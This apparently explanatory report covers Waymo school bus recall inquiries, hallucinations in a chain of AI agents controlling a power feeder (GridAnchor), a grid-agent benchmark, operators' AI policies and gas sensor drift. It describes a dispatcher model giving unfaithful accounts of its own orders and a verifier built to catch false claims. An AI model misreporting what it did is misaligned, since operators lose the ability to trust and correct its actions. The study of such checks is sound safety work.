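On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that NHTSA is examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing, NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. NHTSA treats the total as confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

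Most of the incidents came after the fix, so it did not end them, but it may still have reduced how often they happened. The period before the fix, starting with the wide deployment in mid-September, lasted nine weeks, while the period after it contained about 35 school weeks. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 25 after, for example, the weekly rate would have fallen by about two thirds.

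The quiet period since March could be more informative. Waymo tied 12 citations to the original fault in about seven weeks. At that rate, the 20 or so school weeks between the end of March and early November would have brought about 34, so a true count of zero would mean that something had changed, but not what. *Waymo school bus austin safety robotaxi*, in The Verge Today, reports that Peña told a Senate hearing that Waymo was evaluating each incident and had already added some further software fixes. Waymo may also have changed how its remote workers answer or where its cars drive at school times. Citations also count only the incidents that cameras or witnesses catch and the police decide to pursue.

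Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Cars in the school bus incidents had also stopped and then gone too soon, but those incidents show that such a resemblance is not evidence of a shared cause.

### Telling chance from hidden conditions

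The public record does not establish that random computation caused any of these incidents. Waymo describes a wrong conclusion that followed from a change in prediction, and the NTSB describes a wrong answer from a person. Sampling or rounding could still have changed a close decision, and replaying the cars' sensor logs would be the most direct way to find out.

| What to replay | Result | What it would suggest |
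|---|---|---|
| August release, same log many times | The same decision every time | Conditions in the log determined what the car did |
| August release, same log many times | The decision varies | Random draws, rounding or timing inside the software matter |
| The release before August | The car stays | The update introduced the fault |
| The release with the fix | The car still goes | The fix does not cover this case |
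| The log of 12 January, with "No" changed to "Yes" | The car stays | The worker's answer decided the outcome |

The usual problem with replay is that recorded images no longer fit once the car moves differently than it did in the original drive. A car waiting at a school bus largely avoids this problem, because its recorded images remain correct until it moves off in either the original or the replay. If the car never slowed down in the original, a replay in which it brakes correctly departs from the recording almost at once, and the engineer needs a simulator to continue.

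Counting every encounter with a stopped bus would provide information that replay can't, because the count would include the encounters that the cars handled correctly. Suppose the cars met 12,000 stopped buses and passed 12 of them illegally, a rate of one in 1,000. If all 12 were among the 300 buses that the cars approached from a side street, the rate there would be 4%, and the engineers would have found a condition that matters. If the 12 were spread evenly over angles, light patterns, bus makes and software versions, chance would be a more plausible explanation, although a condition that nobody recorded could produce the same pattern.

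NHTSA asked Waymo for much of this on 3 December 2025, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It requested the number of stopped school buses that each vehicle had encountered, the software version in each incident, the times of requests for remote assistance and any video of the assistance. It also requested video from 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after, combined with a display of the car's planned path and the movements it had predicted for other road users. An incident would fit the August fault if the software had predicted that the bus was about to pull away, but investigators would have to look for another cause if it had predicted that the bus would stay stopped.

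Such a display lets an investigator check what the software calculated at the time, but not whether it would calculate the same thing again. To check that, the investigator would need the raw sensor data, the original software and a computer that can run it, all of which Waymo controls. NHTSA also asked for the results of any simulations Waymo had run. Unless the agency obtains the logs and the software too, it will have to rely on the company's own replays.

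## Power grid control by a chain of agents: false values passed on

A worker in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals, and the car drove past the bus. In a power grid, false information can come from another program. Researchers are building chains of learned agents in which one predicts supply and demand, the next estimates the voltages, and the last decides what batteries and wind farms should do. Each agent treats the numbers it receives as measurements, so a false number can pass down the chain even if every message arrives on time and in the right order.

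### Why language models make things up

The last agent in such a chain may be a language model, and language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this to training and testing that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the tests that developers already compete on.

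*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations. One is a proof that no language model can be free of hallucinations on all possible inputs. The other is that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer answers that match their own views. None of these explanations involves a random draw, so a model can hallucinate even if it always picks the most probable token.

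### When the facts are voltages

Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, apply the word to power grids. They studied a simulated rural *feeder*, a set of lines that carries power from a substation to the surrounding area. It has 97 connection points, or *buses*, at a nominal 20,000 volts. Engineers usually express such voltages in *per unit* (p.u.):

`voltage in p.u. = actual voltage / nominal voltage`

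Here 1 p.u. is 20,000 volts, and the permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. is 19,000 to 21,000 volts. The scale makes different parts of a grid comparable, because 1.05 always means 5% above the nominal voltage.

This feeder's customers draw at most 10.6 megawatts (MW), while its controllable wind and solar plants can generate 45.7 MW. When the plants generate more than the customers use, the surplus flows back towards the substation and raises the voltage along the way. Without control, at least one bus would be outside the permitted voltage range in 31% of the year's 15-minute steps, with voltages of up to 1.08 p.u. A controller can prevent this by charging batteries or by *curtailment*, which means ordering plants to generate less than they could.

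Three agents share this work at every step.

| Agent | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Data about each bus | Demand and available wind and solar power at every bus |
| State estimator | The forecast and the measurements, including voltage meters at 16 buses | The voltage at every bus |
| Dispatcher | The forecast, the highest estimated voltage in each of six zones, and the batteries' charge | Battery power and curtailment for each zone, the highest voltage it expects and the total power it curtails |

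The forecaster and the estimator are small ordinary neural networks. The dispatcher is a very small language model with 0.83 million parameters and a vocabulary of 31 symbols, mostly digits and labels. It learned by imitating an optimisation program that had access to the true state of the feeder. It uses greedy decoding, so it makes no random draws.

### Hallucination by tolerance

Every number that an agent sends is a *claim*, and none comes with a statement of how uncertain it is. If v is the claimed value and v* is the true one, the claim is a *cyber-physical hallucination* when:

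`|v − v*| > ε`

The tolerance ε is 0.01 p.u. for a voltage (200 volts on this feeder), 10% of a device's rating for power, and 5 percentage points for a battery's charge. An order to a battery or a wind farm has no true value to compare with, so Bahi and Masrur count it as a hallucination if it exceeds what the device can do, or if it pushes a voltage more than 0.002 p.u. outside the permitted range when the optimisation program could have found a safe order. They also count it if the dispatcher's statement about the result is wrong by more than the tolerance, or if the message does not follow the required format. Counting a badly formatted message stretches the usual meaning of hallucination, since software can reject it at once.

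A *root* hallucination starts in the agent that sends it. A *propagated* one disappears when the same agent runs again with true inputs. For example, suppose the forecaster overstates the wind and the dispatcher then curtails too much. If the dispatcher gives a sensible order when rerun with the correct forecast, its error was propagated. A root hallucination and the errors it causes in later agents form a *cascade*.

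Bahi and Masrur sort hallucinations into eight types, which include the following. The examples are invented.

| Type | Example | Agents that can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated value | A village's demand appears as 300 kilowatts, plausible on another day, when it is 90 | All three |
| Unit or scale slip | 3 MW becomes 0.3 MW | Forecaster, dispatcher |
| Sign inversion | A battery discharges when it should charge, or 1.03 p.u. becomes 0.97 | Estimator, dispatcher |
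| Stale replay | The forecaster sends the values from an hour or a day ago | All three |
| Swap | Two buses exchange their values | All three |
| Slow drift | An error in one zone grows a little at every step | Forecaster, estimator |
| Unfaithful rationale | The dispatcher curtails 3 MW and reports 1 MW | Dispatcher |

They then measured how often the agents made such errors on 52 test days with no injected faults. The rates below are percentages of claims for the forecaster and estimator, and of steps for the dispatcher.

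| Error | Half the tolerance | Normal tolerance | Twice the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, demand | 3.315 | 0.463 | 0.016 |
| Forecaster, wind and solar | 0.090 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Estimator, voltage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dispatcher, unsafe order | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Dispatcher, wrong statement of highest voltage | 1.242 | 0 | 0 |
| Dispatcher, wrong statement of curtailment | 1.322 | 0.361 | 0 |

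The forecaster's hallucination rate falls by a factor of about 200 between the strictest and the loosest tolerance, so a count of hallucinations means little unless the tolerance, ε, is given. Many of these errors could also be described as ordinary forecasting errors. Each forecast contains nearly a hundred demand values, so even a rate of 0.463% per value put at least one hallucination in 17.3% of the forecaster's messages.

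The 52 days contain 4,992 steps, so the dispatcher's percentages correspond to 18 wrong statements about curtailment and one unsafe order. Seven of these 19 faulty messages resulted from a forecast error. In the 18 cases, the order to the equipment could be good even though the explanation was false. An investigator who relied on the dispatcher's summary would get the wrong figure for the power curtailed.

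### From one wrong number to 21,340 volts

Natural errors were too rare to test a safeguard, so Bahi and Masrur corrupted messages in a closed-loop simulation of 16 days, repeated with three random seeds. Each fault lasted one to four steps. They corrupted messages from the forecaster or the estimator in 257 episodes, and only 3 of these led to an unsafe order that the equipment carried out. Most unsafe orders came from faults in the dispatcher's messages.

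The dispatcher's inputs and training probably explain why it tolerates upstream errors. It receives totals for each zone, so an error at one bus has little weight. It receives only the highest voltage estimate in each zone, so an error at any other bus may have no effect. The program it learned from also kept the voltage 0.004 p.u. inside the limits. To cause a violation, a false input has to be large, err in the dangerous direction and arrive when the feeder is already near a limit. Nothing after the dispatcher dilutes its own errors, so it is the obvious place to put a check, at least on this feeder. A dispatcher that received every bus value separately might be less tolerant of upstream errors.

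In the worst incident, a unit or scale error by the dispatcher raised the voltage at seven buses above the limit, the highest to 1.067 p.u., or 21,340 volts. All the measurements were correct, and no agent reported a problem.

Invented numbers can show how a slip has this effect. Suppose a battery is charging at 3 MW and the highest voltage on the feeder is 1.040 p.u. The dispatcher should keep the battery at 3 MW but writes 0.3. The battery now absorbs 2.7 MW less, and that power flows into the feeder. If each extra megawatt raises the voltage at the most affected bus by 0.01 p.u., then:

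`1.040 + 2.7 × 0.01 = 1.067`

The message is well formed, and 0.3 MW is a normal setting for a battery. The value is wrong only for the wind and demand at that moment, so it would pass a check of its format or range.

### Checking messages against physics

GridAnchor is also the name of the verifier that Bahi and Masrur put between the agents and the equipment. It works in several steps.

It first calculates *residuals*, which are differences that should be close to zero if the claims, the measurements and the laws of electricity agree. It compares the estimator's voltages with the meters, for example, and the power measured at the substation with the total that the forecast implies. It also predicts the voltages that the dispatcher's order would produce:

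`voltages after the order ≈ estimated voltages + S × change in power at each bus`

S is a table of how much one more unit of power at each bus raises the voltage at every other bus. The verifier calculates S once in advance and uses it as a fast approximation of the exact equations. In the invented example, the dispatcher states an expected maximum voltage of 1.040 and the verifier predicts 1.067, so the residual is −0.027. Another residual shows that the order would put the voltage 0.017 above the limit.

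A neural network with 156,000 parameters then turns the residuals into a score for each claim. Real logs contain few labelled hallucinations, so the network was trained on simulated examples of the eight types.

The third step decides which scores are high enough to act on. The verifier keeps the scores of n correct claims from separate calibration days and calculates:

`p = (1 + number of correct claims that scored at least as high) / (n + 1)`

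If none of 9,999 correct claims scored as high as the new one, p is 1/10,000. As long as new correct claims resemble the old ones, at most 5% of them will get a p of 0.05 or less, however the network computes its scores. This method is called *conformal* calibration. The verifier calibrates six kinds of claim separately, because typical scores for battery settings differ from those for voltages.

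A fixed threshold of 0.05 would still be useless here. There are about 300 claims at each step, so it would flag some 15 correct ones every quarter of an hour. The verifier therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m values of p from smallest to largest and finds the last one for which:

`p_i ≤ 0.1 × i / m`

It flags that claim and all those before it. If only one of 300 claims is suspicious, its p-value must be at most 0.1/300, or about 0.00033, to be flagged. The example's p-value of 1/10,000 is below that threshold.

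Next, the network estimates which agent caused the problem. It identified the correct agent in 82.2% of steps with an injected fault. Choosing the first agent in the chain with a flagged claim was correct only 64.5% of the time, because a wrong claim by a later agent also disturbs the residuals of earlier agents.

The verifier then replaces flagged forecasts with the last values that passed, reruns the estimator, and corrects any voltages that still look wrong. If these changes alter the dispatcher's inputs, the verifier requests a new order. Repeating the request with the same inputs would return the same order, because the dispatcher uses greedy decoding.

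If the order still fails, the verifier looks for the smallest change that keeps all predicted voltages within a slightly narrower range, with an upper limit of 1.05 − 0.0067, or about 1.043 p.u. In the example, raising the battery's charging power from 0.3 to 2.67 MW would be enough. With GridAnchor in place, the step with the worst incident ended at 1.043 p.u., as one would expect from a minimal repair.

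The safety margin of 0.0067 allows for errors in the voltage estimates, and its size depends heavily on how engineers measure those errors. The first margin, based on estimates from normal operation, was 0.0017 and covered only 33.2% of the errors in steps that needed repair. The final margin, based on simulated repairs, covered 95.6% of those errors on the test days and 84% during faults in the forecaster or estimator.

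### How well it detects them

Bahi and Masrur compare detectors by the area under the precision–recall curve. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that contain a hallucination, and *recall* is the share of hallucinated messages that the detector flags. Moving the detector's threshold usually raises one and lowers the other, and the area combines the results at all thresholds into one number. A perfect detector scores 1, while flagging at random would score about 0.037 here, because 3.7% of the messages contained an injected or propagated hallucination.

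| Detector | All messages | Forecaster | Estimator | Dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridAnchor | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.967 | 0.905 |
| Autoencoder (learns what normal messages look like) | 0.837 | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.672 |
| Self-consistency | 0.830 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.689 |
| Self-consistency that knows the tolerances | 0.874 | 0.956 | 0.826 | 0.705 |

The autoencoder was the strongest of six ordinary baselines, and GridAnchor's lead over it is well within the margin of error. GridAnchor was trained on labels based on the tolerances, which the baselines were not given. The *self-consistency* check recalculates everything with five forecasters, five estimators and five random samples from the dispatcher, and flags messages that differ from the results. When it was given the tolerances too, it scored higher than GridAnchor overall, though again within the margin of error. Physics gives GridAnchor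 a real advantage only on the dispatcher's messages and, to a lesser extent, the voltage estimates.

It is poor at recognising stale messages, scoring 0.224 on that type. An hour-old forecast was consistent with physics when the forecaster first sent it, and demand may have changed little since. The self-consistency check scored above 0.93 on every type because its other forecasters used current data.

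The self-consistency check, however, flagged only 19.4% of the forecaster's natural errors about demand, compared with 26.9% for GridAnchor. The check's five redundant forecasters had trained on the same data as the original and tended to make the same mistakes. When Bahi and Masrur counted natural hallucinations along with the injected ones, GridAnchor's overall score fell from 0.846 to 0.457, slightly below the autoencoder's 0.489. The higher scores therefore apply mainly to the kinds of fault the researchers had thought of, and a large language model in a real control room may well fail in other ways.

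In steps without an injected fault, the false-alarm rate was 5.07%, against a target of 5%. It rose to 16.74% for correct claims in the same step as a hallucination. On average, 85% of the claims flagged in a step were false alarms. An operator could take a flag as a sign that something in the message was wrong, but the flagged number would usually be correct.

What matters in the end is whether voltages stay within the limits, and here several methods did nearly as well.

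| Protection | Voltages outside the range | Energy curtailed in 16 days | Hallucinated orders carried out, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700% | 30.1 MWh | 37.7 |
| Safety filter on every order, no detector | 0 | 50.0 MWh | 0 |
| Power-flow simulation as detector, with GridAnchor's repair | 0.0002% | 32.2 MWh | 0 |
| GridAnchor | 0 | 32.7 MWh | 0 |
| Optimisation program that knows the true state | 0 | 30.0 MWh | 0 |

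The simulation in the third row is a conventional calculation with no learned part, so much of the benefit evidently comes from checking orders against physics and repairing them. The learned detector adds little in these tests. A utility that cares only about the voltage limits could skip detection and filter every order, but it would waste about 50% more wind and solar energy than GridAnchor does, and the filter would not show which agent had failed. All the tests were simulations, and they ran on the same feeder model that supplied the true values.

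### A test that repeats and an agent that does not

Agents can also do slower control-room work, such as studying what would happen if a short circuit hit a line. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), published in June, is a benchmark for this work. The researchers fix the grid model, the simulator settings, the permitted actions and the scoring code, so the test is deterministic. But the agent may act differently from one run to the next because of sampling, an update to a hosted model, the timing of a tool's reply or a different response to a simulator error. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask only that an agent's success rates and other scores be statistically reproducible.

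In one task, the agent received a computer model of a solar plant whose control settings made it unstable. The agent could change four settings and had five attempts to pass eight tests. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten sessions, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in nine. Opus typically chose 1, 5, 1 and 5 for the settings, while Sonnet chose 0.5, 2, 0.5 and 3.5. If one engineer used Opus and another used Sonnet, they would submit different models of the same plant, though both would have passed the tests.

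In the other, the agent ranked ten possible short circuits by severity, simulated the three worst and tested countermeasures.

| Model | Successful runs out of ten |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 | 10 each |
| Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | 9 each |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0 |

Ten runs are too few to show much about the differences between the highest-scoring models. Seven successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. Zhang and colleagues found that the failures of Haiku and Qwen came mainly from trouble operating the simulation software rather than from wrong reasoning about the grid.

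The voltage estimates are more worrying than the success rates. After one of the short circuits, the lowest voltage in the full simulation was 0.655 p.u. The median estimates of the five models that could do the task ranged from 0.679 to 0.72, with three between 0.695 and 0.697. All five were too high, so they made the fault look milder than it was. They would all count as hallucinations under GridAnchor's tolerance of 0.01 p.u., although that tolerance was not designed for the seconds after a short circuit. The agents had based their estimates on a shared memory of similar cases, which may explain why they erred in the same direction. Neither repeating the runs nor switching models would have exposed the error. The workflow caught it by requiring the agent to simulate the worst cases before finishing.

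### What grid operators allow in 2026

The best-documented system in a real control room helps the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of California's grid, check requests to take power plants and lines out of service for maintenance. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that its agents now analyse more than 500 requests each night in under eight minutes, before the staff start work. The human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. During the pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote on the operator's behalf in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the AI's suggestions would "remain advisory".

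A person at the end of the chain can stop a false value that looks odd, but may not notice a plausible one. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the first measure of success was how much time the system saved. That measure doesn't show how many wrong statements the reviewers accepted. At the panel Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that stale data leads to hallucinations and possibly to cascading failures. Stale data is also the kind of fault that GridAnchor mostly missed.

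Chinese grid companies use AI both to assist human dispatchers and to give orders directly. In Jiaxing, an AI "virtual chief dispatcher" helps the human dispatcher on duty handle faults, China Daily (2025) reports. In a pilot in Xinchang County, the agent gives orders itself. Xinhua reports that on a sunny June day with too much solar power, it ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how five lines were operating. That agent was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and the report doesn't mention a language model. Such autonomy still seems unusual. An expert quoted by Dialogue Earth said that AI in Chinese grid dispatch mostly assists people, partly because the law does not settle who is responsible for its errors.

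British policy is moving in a similar direction. According to *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, a summary by the trade association AMO, the energy regulator Ofgem concluded from a trial in July 2026 that AI should support human decisions, not replace them. The trial looked mainly at investment decisions. *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2025), a review for the government whose full report appeared in September 2026, recommends clear governance for increasing autonomy. This suggests that advisory use may be only a stage.

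Record-keeping may be a more immediate obstacle. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) says most utilities "could not reconstruct" an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons.

### Replaying a false value

That reconstruction should be fairly easy with a dispatcher like the one in GridAnchor. Its weights would fit in about 3.3 megabytes at four bytes each, and its prompts and answers for a day total fewer than 25,000 symbols (96 steps of at most 256 symbols each). An investigator who reruns the logged prompt with greedy decoding and the same arithmetic should get the same false value every time.

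The investigator can then change one input and run the dispatcher again. If correcting the wind forecast removes the false value, the error came from upstream. If the dispatcher still writes 0.3 MW instead of 3 MW, the error started with the dispatcher. If the dispatcher sampled its answers, the same test would take many runs. Suppose it made the error in 30% of runs with the original forecast and 25% with the corrected one. The investigator would need over a thousand runs with each forecast to show that the rates differ, and even then could not say whether the forecast had caused the error that day.

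The hardest step is obtaining the corrected input. In a simulation, the true demand at every bus is known, but on a real feeder like this one, only 16 of 97 buses would have voltage meters. The investigator would have to estimate demand at the others, perhaps from customers' meters, and the conclusion about which agent was at fault could depend on that estimate.

A dispatcher that behaves repeatably can still let the voltage rise too high. Suppose one dispatcher makes a unit error at random in one step out of 1,000, or about 35 times a year. Another makes the same error only when strong wind coincides with low demand, also in 35 steps a year. The random errors would mostly occur in harmless conditions, and the next step would usually correct them after 15 minutes. The repeatable errors would all occur when the feeder was closest to its upper voltage limit, and they could continue for hours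 because the weather can last that long. If a utility installed the same dispatcher on 50 similar feeders in one region, all 50 could make the same error on the same night.

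## Industrial gas sensors: readings that drift after training

Chemical gas sensors develop on their own the kind of slow drift that researchers simulated in the power grid by adding an error that grew a little at every step. The readings for the same gas can change even when the software does not, whereas in the school bus case a software update changed how cars behaved on the same roads.

### The same 16 sensors for 36 months

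Industry mostly uses metal-oxide gas sensors, which are cheap and easy to operate. Each contains a heated layer whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts with its surface. Each sensor responds to many gases, so engineers combine several types and train a classifier to recognise each gas from the pattern of responses.

Alexander Vergara and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, exposed the same 16 sensors to ethanol, ethylene, ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone and toluene over 36 months, and introduced the data in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012). *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes the procedure. Each measurement took 350 seconds, with 50 seconds of clean air, 100 of one gas and 200 of clean air again. Software reduced each recording to 128 numbers, eight per sensor, such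 as the size of the change in resistance and how fast it rose and fell. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) contains all 13,910 measurements in ten chronological batches.

*Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) lists several reasons the readings drift. The sensing surface reorganises with age, and molecules of earlier gases or contaminants stick to it, sometimes permanently. Temperature, humidity and pressure also affect the response. According to *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift* (Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen, 2020), contact with gas changes the sensor irreversibly, so each measurement slightly alters the sensor before the next one.

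### What happens to a classifier trained in the first two months

A support vector machine (SVM), a standard type of classifier, identifies the gas correctly in 98.9% to 100% of cases when the training and test measurements come from the same batch. *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (Zhang and Zhang, 2015) reports accuracies for later batches.

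| Test batch | Months | SVM trained on batch 1 | SVM trained on the previous batch | Vergara's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3–10 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| 3 | 11–13 | 61.0% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 50.9% | 90.1% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 16 | 18.3% | 56.4% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 28.3% | 42.5% | 69.0% |
| 7 | 21 | 28.8% | 83.5% | 69.5% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 20.1% | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| 9 | 24 and 30 | 34.3% | 63.0% | 77.0% |
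| 10 | 36 | 34.5% | 22.6% | 65.0% |
| Average | | 38.9% | 68.0% | 80.0% |

By month 16, the first classifier was less accurate than a program that always answered "ammonia". Such a program would have scored 32% on batch 5, where 63 of the 197 measurements were ammonia, and 49% on batch 8, where the classifier scored 20.1%.

The *ensemble* consists of one SVM trained on each past batch, with each SVM's vote weighted by its accuracy on the newest labelled batch. If three SVMs have weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.95, the last one outvotes the other two combined. On average the ensemble scored 41 percentage points higher than the SVM trained on batch 1, but simply retraining on the previous batch gained 29 of those points. Both methods need far more labelled data than the SVM trained on batch 1. By batch 10 the ensemble had used 10,310 measurements of known gases, which would take about six weeks of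 nonstop measuring.

### How far to trust these figures

Warner and colleagues rebuilt the ensemble and tested it on five of the gases, leaving out toluene. Their average accuracy for batches 3 to 10 was 76.4%, reasonably close to the original 80.8%, but the accuracy on individual batches was not reproducible. They got 63.1% on batch 5, where the original result was 94.0%, and 90.0% on batch 6, where it was 69.0%. The missing toluene is unlikely to explain the drop on batch 5, which contains none. They also scaled the 128 numbers differently, which may matter more.

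*Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Two-Dimensional Classifier Ensemble* points out that the sensors had spent the five months before batch 10 below their operating temperature, when contaminants easily stick to them. The results for this batch therefore reflect restarting after a long shutdown more than gradual ageing. In October 2013, the repository corrected corrupted values in the last 120 of the batch's 3,600 measurements. The correction could change a reported accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, but anyone comparing results from before and after that date should check which file the researchers used.

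Dennler and colleagues found a more serious flaw in a related dataset, which Vergara's group recorded in a wind tunnel and published in 2013. Vergara's group had measured the gases in blocks, often weeks apart, instead of in random order. The sensors drifted between blocks, so their readings revealed the date and therefore the gas. A classifier identified the correct gas out of ten 94.3% of the time from readings taken before the gas was released. On a less affected subset with three gases, after correction for drift, accuracy was only slightly above 60%. At least 17 publications had used the full dataset to test gas classifiers.

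This criticism doesn't apply directly to the ten-batch data, because Fonollosa and colleagues report injecting the gases in random order. Outsiders cannot check the order, however, because the public files contain processed numbers and batch labels but no timestamps for individual measurements. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, released a new 12-month dataset partly because some older datasets are outdated or lack experimental detail.

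### Did the readings change, or their meaning?

The mix of gases also varies between batches, as *Anchor PCA* (2026) notes. Toluene accounts for 74 of the 445 measurements in batch 1, 5 of 1,244 in batch 2, none in batches 3 to 5, and 467 of 2,300 in batch 6. The falling accuracies therefore combine several changes. If x is the reading and y is the gas, then:

`p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)`

*Input drift* changes p(x), how often each reading occurs. *Concept drift* changes p(y | x), the probability of each gas given the reading. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey, uses the terms virtual drift for the first and real drift for the second. How often each gas occurs, p(y), can also change.

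Suppose a single sensor reads about 30 for ammonia and 50 for ethanol, and the classifier answers "ethanol" above 40.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the classifier | Do unlabelled readings show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The plant uses more concentrated ethanol, which reads 60 | None, since 60 is still above 40 | Yes |
| Relation between reading and gas | Ageing weakens all responses by 30%, so ethanol reads 35 | It reports ethanol as ammonia | Usually, because the readings shift too |
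| Frequency of the gases | Ammonia causes nine leaks in ten instead of half | An unclear reading near 40 is now probably ammonia, so the threshold should rise | Yes, as more readings near 30 |

Unlabelled readings can show that something has changed, but often not what. They can also fail to show a change that makes every answer wrong. If both gases were equally common and their readings swapped, the overall distribution would stay the same, and only measurements of known gases would reveal the error.

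A drop in accuracy does not show what caused it. In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), a study of industrial 3D printing, the detector raised an alarm although the researchers had added no new disturbance. The nozzle had risen as the part grew, which took the process outside the conditions covered by most of the model's recent training data. The paper's method does not distinguish input drift from concept drift.

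### A test that can run continuously

One way to detect drift is to keep a running score, E, which starts at 1. The test picks a range of readings that contained a share p of the reference data and bets that the share is now q. After each new reading:

`inside the range: new E = old E × q / p`

`outside the range: new E = old E × (1 − q) / (1 − p)`

Suppose half of the reference readings for ethanol were below 50, and the test compares this with an alternative of 80%. Each new reading below 50 multiplies E by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each reading above it multiplies E by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Without drift, the average factor is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, so E does not grow on average. The threshold for a 5% risk of a false alarm is 1/0.05 = 20. Six low readings in a row bring E to 16.8, and a seventh brings it to 26.8 and sets off the alarm. If one of the first seven readings is high and all the others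 are low, the alarm goes off at the tenth reading.

The 5% limit holds however long the test runs. Ordinary tests lose this protection if engineers repeat them after every reading. In simulations without drift, *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) found that the common Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated this way at a nominal 5% level, gave a false alarm in over 60% of runs within 2,500 readings.

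That paper's test works like the example but chooses its ranges automatically, by betting that new values will avoid the widest gaps between earlier ones. The researchers used batches 1 to 3 as the reference and tested 120 measurements from the later batches. Their test raised an alarm after 17 measurements, in batch 5. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test corrected for repeated testing raised one after 88, in batch 9.

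The early alarm was partly luck, because the procedure selects measurements at random and adds random numbers. Over 1,000 repetitions, the new test detected drift in 91.4% of runs and took 69 measurements on average, counting runs without an alarm as 120. The corrected older test detected drift in 76% of runs and took 98 measurements on average. An engineer who wants to show later why an alarm did or did not go off would have to save the random seed.

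This application needs labels because it first subtracts the response expected for the known gas and concentration, so that a different mix of gases is not mistaken for sensor drift. A plant could obtain these labels by regularly releasing a reference gas, which Dennler and colleagues recommend for anyone collecting sensor data.

### Freeze the model or keep training it?

A frozen classifier always gives the same answer for the same 128 numbers, so an investigator can repeat its decisions years later. By then, however, the sensors have drifted and produce different numbers for the same gas.

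Dong, Li and Yajima (2026) take the opposite approach in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, where the network adjusts itself to each new measurement before classifying the gas. It needs no labels because it treats its highest-scoring answer as correct. If it already mistakes ethanol for ammonia, though, the update could reinforce the error. The network may also classify the same measurement differently on different days, and two identical units will diverge if they are exposed to different gases. Dong and colleagues report better accuracy than the 2012 ensemble on the ten batches, but they compare each method on its best gas, which doesn't show how well it handles the others.

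A few new labels can greatly improve accuracy. Zhang and Zhang trained a classifier on batch 1 plus 30 labelled measurements from each batch they tested, counting each new measurement a thousand times as heavily as an old one. Accuracy averaged 87.0% but was only 53.6% on batch 10. Thirty measurements take just under three hours. The method sets some of its weights at random, so two engineers with the same data would get different models unless they used the same random seed.

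Models in real manufacturing plants also seem to benefit from updates. *Lessons Learned from Deploying Adaptive Machine Learning Agents with Limited Data* (2025) covers models that estimate glucose and other substances in bioreactors, the tanks in which manufacturers grow cells. Updated models did significantly better than unchanged ones, and real-time updates worked better than daily ones.

Updating a model also carries risks. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026), a study of industrial sintering, warns that training on recent samples can fit a model to random noise. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026), which studies a 660-megawatt power plant, cites *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses what it learned earlier. The gas data show how much discarding older knowledge can reduce accuracy. Batch 5 contains no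 toluene, so an SVM trained only on that batch must misclassify all the toluene in batch 6, a fifth of that batch's samples. It scored 42.5%, while the ensemble, which still included classifiers from the first two batches, scored 69.0%.

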